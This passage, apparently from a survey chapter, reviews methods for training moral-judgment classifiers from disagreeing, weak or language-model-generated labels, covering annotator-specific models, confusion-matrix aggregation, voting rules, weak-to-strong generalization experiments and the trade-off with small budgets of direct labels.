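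For each foundation, BERT gives a tweet three scores: one for the virtue (such as care), one for the vice (such as harm) and one for neither. An "annotator layer" then adjusts the scores for the person whose label the model is predicting. In the simpler version, each annotator has three numbers, which the layer adds to the three scores. Suppose a tweet scores 1.0 for care, 0 for harm and 1.5 for neither. The predicted probabilities are 33%, 12% and 55%, so the model predicts "neither". For an annotator whose adjustments are +1 for care and 0 for the other two, the probabilities become 57%, 8% and 35%, so the model predicts "care". The more complex version gives each annotator a full set of weights, so two annotators can respond differently to the same features of a tweet.

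| Model | Average F1 on individual labels |
|---|---|
| BERT without the layer | 62.6 |
| Three adjustments per annotator | 66.8 |
| Full set of weights per annotator | 72.8 |

Using the full weights helped most on purity and authority, where annotators agreed less than they did on care and fairness. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the disagreement, which is not just noise.

That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that the model learned moral perspectives. An annotator who always chose "neither" would be the easiest to predict. When the researchers replaced the learned adjustments with a count of how often each annotator used each label, performance was about the same. Much of the simpler version's gain may therefore come from how readily people mark anything as moral. The researchers also had no information about the annotators' politics or backgrounds, which could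 have shown whether the patterns match their values.

The method is weaker when a developer wants one answer. To get a merged prediction, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators. The simpler version matched the merged labels about as well as ordinary BERT, but the more complex version did substantially worse. Annotators had labelled different topics, so the model had to predict how people would label tweets on topics they had never labelled. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that many applications need a single label.

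Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022), in *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, also found little benefit from modeling disagreement when predictions are merged. They trained classifiers on about 380,000 tweets to detect borderline abuse. Neither models of individual raters nor a method that weighted raters by estimated accuracy did significantly better than training on the majority vote, and soft labels helped only slightly. But the reference labels were also majority votes, so a model couldn't score higher by predicting the minority's answer. A developer who needs only the majority's answer and has plenty of data can probably keep training on the majority vote.

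### Models that assume one hidden answer

A different way to model annotators is to assume that each text has a true label and estimate what kinds of mistakes each person makes. Ren's 2025 conference abstract, *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, gives no results but describes an annotator layer that estimates a confusion matrix for each person. The matrix gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For example, it could show that someone recognises care in 60% of the texts that express it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others.

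Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used confusion matrices to evaluate language models without relying on majority labels. They combined the Twitter corpus with collections of news passages and Reddit comments, for a total of over 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. For text *i*, the probability that the true label is *k* is

P(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ),

where πₖ is how common label *k* is and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) is the probability that annotator *j* gives the observed answer when the truth is *k*.

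This formula can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose 20% of texts express care, and three annotators each notice it half the time. Two of them also mark care in 10% of the texts that don't express it, but the third does so in only 2%. If only the third annotator marks a text, the probability that it expresses care is 66%, although the other two voted against it.

The researchers added each language model as one more annotator and ranked it by balanced accuracy. This measure averages how often an annotator marks a moral foundation when it is present and how often the annotator leaves it unmarked when it is absent. They report that the models typically ranked in the top 25% of annotators. Claude Sonnet 4 was between the 71st and 100th percentiles on every foundation in every collection. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually ranked high too, but both were at the 43rd percentile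 for fairness on Reddit, where there were only six human coders. The three models were between the 42nd and 54th percentiles at judging whether a tweet had any moral content.

The models' advantage came from missing fewer of the cases in which a foundation was supposedly present, an average of 19.4% compared with 52.7% for people. But they raised more false alarms, 16.1% compared with 10.1%. Whether people really missed half the moral content depends on the inferred truth, which the language model's own answers helped to determine. The news passages had an average of only 1.3 human labels each, so the model's answer was a large part of the evidence used to score it, which could easily have raised its rank.

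In one Reddit comment, a user asks whether "Macron should dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator marked any moral language in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Skorski and Landowska count this as a human error, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the similar cases that Skorski and Landowska selected. But people could reasonably disagree about how much moral meaning to read into a short political comment.

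Skorski and Landowska say that their method captures inherent human disagreement, but its assumption of one true label limits how well it can do so. If two answers are equally common and every annotator is right 70% of the time, a 6–4 vote gives the leading answer a probability of 84%. A 60–40 vote gives it a probability above 99.9999%, although 40% of people still disagree. The method measures doubt about which answer is true, which disappears as votes accumulate, while vote shares measure how many people hold each view.

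### Error or dissent?

If the four people who defended skipping the wedding misread the story, a developer should use the majority label. If they think nobody owes a cousin a costly trip, the majority label leaves out their moral view. The vote could be 6–4 in either case, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which is true.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls a label an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a technical fault. It treats the rest as genuine variation. In two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and the paper cites an estimate that error alone explains fewer than 25% of those cases. The share of errors may differ for moral questions.

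*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted even as more ratings were collected. Persistence alone doesn't show that the disagreement is genuine, because careless mistakes would persist too. If everyone slipped 30% of the time, each item would settle at 70 to 30 however many people voted. Stronger evidence is that some items settle near unanimity and others near an even split, since carelessness alone should affect all items about equally.

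Going back to the same people is more informative. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained each label and then, at least a month later, judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer endorsed it, even if somebody else did. This separates mistakes from considered disagreement, but each annotator took about 26 hours to label and explain 500 items. With moral questions, a developer would also have to ask whether someone who rejects an old answer had misread the story or, like two of the kidney interviewees, has changed their mind.

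An easier way to tell careless annotators from dissenters is to include clear cases. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the items will get about a tenth of the clear two-option cases wrong. Most dissenters will get them right and differ from the majority only on particular kinds of case. But someone who objects to all meat-eating may dissent on cases that everyone else finds obvious. Repeating some items would help, because a dissenter should give the same answer each time.

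Agreement with other annotators is a common but poor test of whether an annotator is careful. Lourie and colleagues used a method that infers reliability from agreement to screen the workers who compared pairs of actions. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people who consistently hold an unusual view, which makes the remaining labels look more unanimous than the population is.

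### When a system needs one answer

Even if every dissenter is sincere, a moderation system has to remove a post or leave it up. Developers often settle such cases by vote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this moves the moral reasoning into the design of the vote and does not, as some developers hope, let them avoid taking sides on moral questions. Someone still has to decide who gets a vote, what to ask them and how to combine their answers, and each of those decisions needs a moral justification.

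In the forum data, the label can depend on how the votes are combined. Suppose four of the ten people judging a story blame its author, three blame the other party and three blame nobody. Lourie and colleagues use the verdict with the most votes as the story's single label, so the author is in the wrong. Chen and colleagues group the verdicts by whether the author is at fault, so the author is cleared by six votes to four. Both methods are reasonable, and the votes don't determine which one to use.

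Baum and Slavkovik also argue that a vote can't replace weighing the considerations at stake. Their main example is the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. A moderator has to weigh the child's dignity and the distress the photograph may cause against its historical importance. A count of "remove" and "keep" votes doesn't show whether voters considered any of this, or whether they knew what the photograph was. Baum and Slavkovik's objection is more specific than that of Delphi's critics because they identify what a majority label leaves out.

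The best reply is that moral reasoning doesn't produce agreement either. After everyone has weighed dignity against history, some people will still want to remove the photograph, and the system has to do something. Baum and Slavkovik accept this, don't reject voting, and say that systems need some form of aggregation to handle disagreement. But they dispute a 2024 proposal by Conitzer and co-authors that social choice theory, the study of voting rules, should guide how developers use conflicting human feedback.

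Choosing a voting rule is a moral decision, but it may be easier than the original question. People who will never agree about the photograph might agree that each person gets one vote, or that removal should require two thirds of the votes. Agreeing on the rule would give the losing side a reason to accept the result, though it wouldn't show that the result is right.

A system needs a single answer only when it acts, which weakens the case for training it on majority labels. A developer who trains on vote shares can still remove a post when the model predicts that more than half of people would object. The developer can also raise the threshold to two thirds, send close cases to a human moderator, or let users set stricter filters for themselves. Majority labels build the 50% threshold into every training example, so changing it later requires the original votes, which may no longer exist.

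## Can a model do better than the weak labels it was trained on?

A model can make fewer mistakes than its training labels contain if those mistakes are random, as with the clerk who copied the kidney choices. It can sometimes avoid systematic mistakes too. Suppose a developer has 1,000 stories in which someone breaks a promise. In half of them, the person had no excuse, so the correct label is "wrong". In the other half, the person stopped to help in an emergency, so the correct label is "fine". One fifth of the stories in each half are long. A careless labeller mislabels 20% of the stories at random, while an impatient labeller mislabels every long story, so each makes 200 mistakes.

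| Kind of story | Number | Correct label | Careless labeller ("wrong" / "fine") | Impatient labeller ("wrong" / "fine") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no excuse | 400 | Wrong | 320 / 80 | 400 / 0 |
| Short, emergency | 400 | Fine | 80 / 320 | 0 / 400 |
| Long, no excuse | 100 | Wrong | 80 / 20 | 0 / 100 |
| Long, emergency | 100 | Fine | 20 / 80 | 100 / 0 |

A model that returns the more common label in each row gets all 1,000 stories right if trained on the careless labels, but gets all 200 long stories wrong if trained on the impatient ones.

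A model that ignored length would do better. Of the 500 stories with no excuse, 400 are labelled "wrong", and of the 500 emergencies, 400 are labelled "fine", so the model would get every story right by learning the majority label for each group. Systematic mistakes therefore do less harm if they depend on a feature the model is slow to learn.

Whether a model first learns the correct labels or the weak labels' mistakes depends partly on its earlier training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used labels from simple rules to train text classifiers from versions of the language model RoBERTa that had previously learned from 1 million, 10 million or 100 billion words of general text. Models with little earlier training tended to fit the rules' labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to beat the rules. With a lot of earlier training, a model's early predictions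 matched the correct labels better than the rules' labels, although it had been trained only on the latter. With further training, it learned more of the rules' mistakes.

### Training a large model on a small model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using labels from a small language model. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could train future models more capable than themselves, so they used the small model to stand in for people.

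They split each dataset in half and trained the small model on the correct labels for one half. The small model then labelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

If the small supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (78 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite being trained on weak labels.

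Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, each with two roughly equally common answers. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, though with the smallest supervisor the median was about 25%. When the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the researchers list why recovery was lower as an open question.

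They then changed the training target so that the student could overrule its supervisor. The new target for an answer is

(1 − α)*w* + α*s*,

where *w* is the probability that the supervisor gives the answer, and *s* is 1 if the student currently favours that answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during training. If the supervisor gives "wrong" a probability of 0.3 but the student favours "wrong", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards its own verdict. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

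The method assumes that the developer knows roughly how common each answer is. In these experiments, the student had to favour each answer on half the cases in every batch. An even split suits a balanced dataset, but a developer would have to adjust it for a forum where few posts break the rules.

On factual questions, a large model's answer usually draws on more information than a small model's. On moral questions, overruling the labels is less clearly an improvement. If a developer wants to predict the opinions of Swiss nurses, and the model's answers come mostly from English-language websites, letting the model overrule the labels may replace the nurses' opinions with those of website users. The developer would notice this only by testing the model on direct labels from nurses.

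### Results on moral questions

Four of the 22 tasks (justice, duties, virtues and well-being) came from ETHICS. The published plots identify datasets only by number, for confidentiality, so they don't show how much of the gap the students recovered on moral questions. The closest available result is an average over seven tasks, three of them from ETHICS. On many of the seven, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with full training. These models had probably already learned most of what the labels could teach, as Delphi seems to have done before its moral training.

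Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, give separate results for the ETHICS scenarios about everyday morality. Each supervisor learned from 6,955 of the dataset's own labels, then labelled another 6,955 scenarios for the student. The table shows accuracy on the original test set.

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, filtered labels | Student, reweighted labels | Ceiling |
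|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | 76.5% | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 89.8% |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 86.5% |

With ordinary training, every student did worse than its supervisor. Copying the supervisor's mistakes can't fully explain this, because the student trained on Llama2-7B's labels scored 60.5%, and copying those labels perfectly would have given it 79.0%. The students evidently failed to learn even what their supervisors got right. The same training settings worked well with correct labels, so the cause is unclear.

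The two remedies, filtering and reweighting, rely on how consistent the supervisor's answers are. Guo and Yang ask it each question several times, with the possible answers in a different order each time. Filtering keeps the half of the scenarios on which its answers vary least, and reweighting gives more weight to its more frequent answers. On ETHICS, where each question has only two possible answers, the check presumably consists of asking each question in both orders.

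Both remedies raised accuracy by 7–20 percentage points over ordinary training, though each beat the supervisor in only two of the four cases. Some of the gain may come from the students' training questions, which also had their answers in varied orders. Checking for consistency can catch random mistakes, but a supervisor with a strong bias would still pass. Filtering would then keep the biased labels and discard scenarios where uncertainty was justified.

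This procedure needs 6,955 correct labels to train the supervisor. Training the student on those labels instead would be simpler and would probably give 84–90% accuracy, because the results in the ceiling column come from the same number of labels from the same dataset. Weak-to-strong training is useful for simulating a future in which nobody can supply correct labels, but a developer who already has them should use them directly.

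Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tested the same idea on two tasks related to safety, using models that were already old, in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. For one task, they had GPT-2 small label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe, then trained GPT-2 medium on those labels. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling was 0.863, so the PGR was 0.18. The unsafe requests came from existing benchmarks and ChatGPT wrote the safe ones, so the models may partly have learned to tell the two writing styles apart.

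Next, several supervisors voted on each label. The student's score rose slightly, to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisors' score rose more. A developer who compared the two methods by PGR alone would choose the student with the lower score.

On the other task, models continued a piece of text and an automatic scorer rated how toxic the result was. The average score (lower is better) was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Their formula gives a PGR of (0.222 − 0.259)/(0.200 − 0.259) = 0.627.

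All these models are now several generations old. Later research focuses on when a student should rely on its labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognise questions the student can answer by itself, then use the student's own answers for those. They report better results than competing methods on three benchmarks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several supervisors and lets the student learn how much weight to give each. The student typically gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even without information about their accuracy.

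These refinements haven't removed the need for correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, but still describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, under its theoretical assumptions, a model trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student trained for too long eventually fits its supervisor's mistakes.

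Selective methods also face a difficulty specific to moral questions. It is fairly clear what it means for a model to be able to answer a chemistry question. But when people disagree about whether someone may skip a cousin's wedding to save money, a student model's confidence doesn't necessarily show that it can answer the question well.

### Do people's mistakes resemble a small model's?

The main objection to applying these results to moral labels is that crowds and rules may make different mistakes from a small language model. Burns and colleagues raise it too. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, which suggests that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to learn. People's mistakes may be much easier to learn, because large models train on text that people wrote.

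The researchers tested how much the kind of mistake matters by making sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. On science questions, a student trained on labels with random mistakes was far more accurate than those labels. When the mistakes were designed so that the student could reproduce them exactly, it was only a little more accurate than its labels. The researchers also mislabelled the longest questions, much as the impatient labeller did with long stories, and the student learned those mistakes much faster than it learned the mistakes of a small model.

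In the most extreme version, they added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, so the student could match its training labels by copying the verdict. The student then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Even with the method that lets it overrule its supervisor, the student recovered only about 5%, down from around 80%.

Rules of thumb are close to that extreme, because a model that sees both patients' ages can easily reproduce "choose the younger patient". In the kidney survey, the unweighted rules matched an estimated 80.7% of people's choices, the classifier trained on their labels matched 81.1%, and the one trained on direct labels matched 86.0%. That is a PGR of about 0.08, which is hard to distinguish from zero because the 80.7% is an estimate. The classifier was a random forest, so its only information about people's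 opinions came from the labels. A language model would have more information from its earlier training, but the ones that Dickerson and colleagues tested had rigid preferences of their own about kidney patients.

The experiment with dress codes and school meals is better evidence about people because online workers supplied both the weak and the direct labels. In that experiment, the models did learn the factual labels' bias towards finding violations.

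A language model may learn a prejudice that crowd workers share especially easily, because its earlier training data probably contained the same prejudice and the labels then reinforce it.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their tasks may have been artificially easy, because the models' training text already included people's answers to similar questions. This matters less for predicting what people think, since a developer's model will also have been trained on those opinions. The problem is more serious if the goal is to improve on common opinion, because the better answers may be rare in the training text. The researchers suggest having third-grade pupils label data for a current model. For moral judgment, developers could train a model on quick crowd answers, then test it on the verdicts of people who had discussed each case at length.

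### Spending a small budget on direct labels

Methods for learning from weak labels often also use some correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues asked whether those correct labels would be more useful as training data. They tested five methods on eight English datasets, none about ethics, with tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive.

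Without the correct labels, all the methods did about as well as the rules' own labels or worse. A model trained directly on about 10 correct labels for each possible answer overtook COSINE, one of the best methods, on most of the text-classification tasks. Finding names in text took more, up to 400 labelled sentences on one dataset, but this was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE had used. For a moral classifier with two answers, 10 per answer would mean 20 direct labels, though moral stories may well be harder to classify than film reviews.

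A developer can also combine weak and correct labels by training on the weak ones first and then on the correct ones. This procedure matched or beat the more elaborate methods. But with 50 correct labels per answer, or 500 correctly labeled sentences for the name-finding tasks, starting with weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Which cases receive correct labels also matters. The combined procedure worked best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the weak ones, and it did substantially worse when more than 70% agreed. If the weak labels are 80% accurate, they will agree with the correct labels too often in a random sample. Asking people about cases where the weak label is doubtful, such as when two rules conflict or the crowd's majority was slim, would be better. The developer would still need a separate random sample for testing, because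 testing on doubtful cases would make the model look worse than it is.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, training a large model on weak labels seemed to make the relevant distinction easier to find in the model's internal features, even though many of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier fitted to those features with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy without this training and 78% after it. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

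In reply to *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhang and colleagues argued that its datasets were too easy. Besides the tasks with many possible answers described earlier, they tested a legal task in which a model had to find eight kinds of unfair term in online contracts. A law student wrote the rules after the team had looked at only 24 labelled examples. A model trained first on the rules' labels stayed about 5% ahead of one trained only on correct labels, even when the latter used all 200 correct labels set aside for the comparison.

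The difference probably comes from how rare unfair terms are. More than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, presumably the ordinary terms, so 200 labels would include fewer than 20 unfair ones, or about two of each kind. Rules can find more examples in thousands of unlabelled sentences. A similar shortage arises for moderation systems that have to recognise several rare but serious violations, but not for classifiers that label everyday stories "right" or "wrong".

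The kidney survey shows how cheap direct labels can be when there are few possible cases. A developer who put each of the 28 questions to three people and kept the majority answers would match about 80.7% of all answers, according to the scores that Freedman and colleagues fitted. This equals the estimate for the unweighted rules, and at under four cents a choice, the 84 answers would cost about three dollars. Ranking the rules by popularity does better still, reaching the highest match possible under the same scores. The Moral Machine has too many possible dilemmas for this approach, so a developer would need a model that generalises from the dilemmas people have answered.

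### Labels written by language models

In weak-to-strong experiments, the labels come from a less capable model than the student. Developers can also do the reverse, using a large language model to label data for a smaller, cheaper classifier. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) did this with UK Employment Tribunal decisions in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Their study concerns case outcomes, not ethics, but it uses the same combination of cheap training labels and expert test labels.

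DeepSeek, a large language model, used the tribunal's written judgments to label each claim as won by the claimant, lost, or having some other outcome. This produced 32,030 training labels, and a human expert labelled another 1,128 claims for testing. The classifiers received only a brief description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes with equal weight.

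| Predictor, given only the description and summary | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best classifier trained on DeepSeek's labels | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek with five labelled examples | 0.54 |
| Two legal experts | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek with no examples | 0.47 |

The classifier therefore outperformed the model that had labelled its training data. But DeepSeek had much better information when it wrote the labels, because it could read the full judgment, including the outcome. Moral cases rarely come with a document that gives the right answer, so a model that labels them usually lacks this advantage over the classifier trained on its labels.

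Hints in the text also contributed to the high score. The summaries come from judgments written after the decision, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. A classifier that used only 200 of these phrases scored 0.56. But when the researchers removed the phrases before training, the full classifier's score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. Moral datasets may contain similar hints. Someone writing a story about an immoral act might describe the character as sneering or greedy, and a classifier could learn those words instead of what makes the act wrong.

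None of the classifiers learned from expert labels, so the study by Watson and colleagues doesn't show how much accuracy DeepSeek's labels cost.

For moral labels, the risk seems greatest on contested cases. In the comparison by Machidon and colleagues, leading language models matched the majority verdict on ETHICS items about as often as individual annotators matched one another, so a model's labels may be good enough for clear cases. But on forum dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. A classifier trained on those verdicts would learn a consensus that doesn't exist, and more labels from the same model would reinforce it. Before labelling a dataset this way, a developer could collect several people's answers to each of a few hundred cases, including contested ones, and check whether the model's verdicts are divided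 where people's are.
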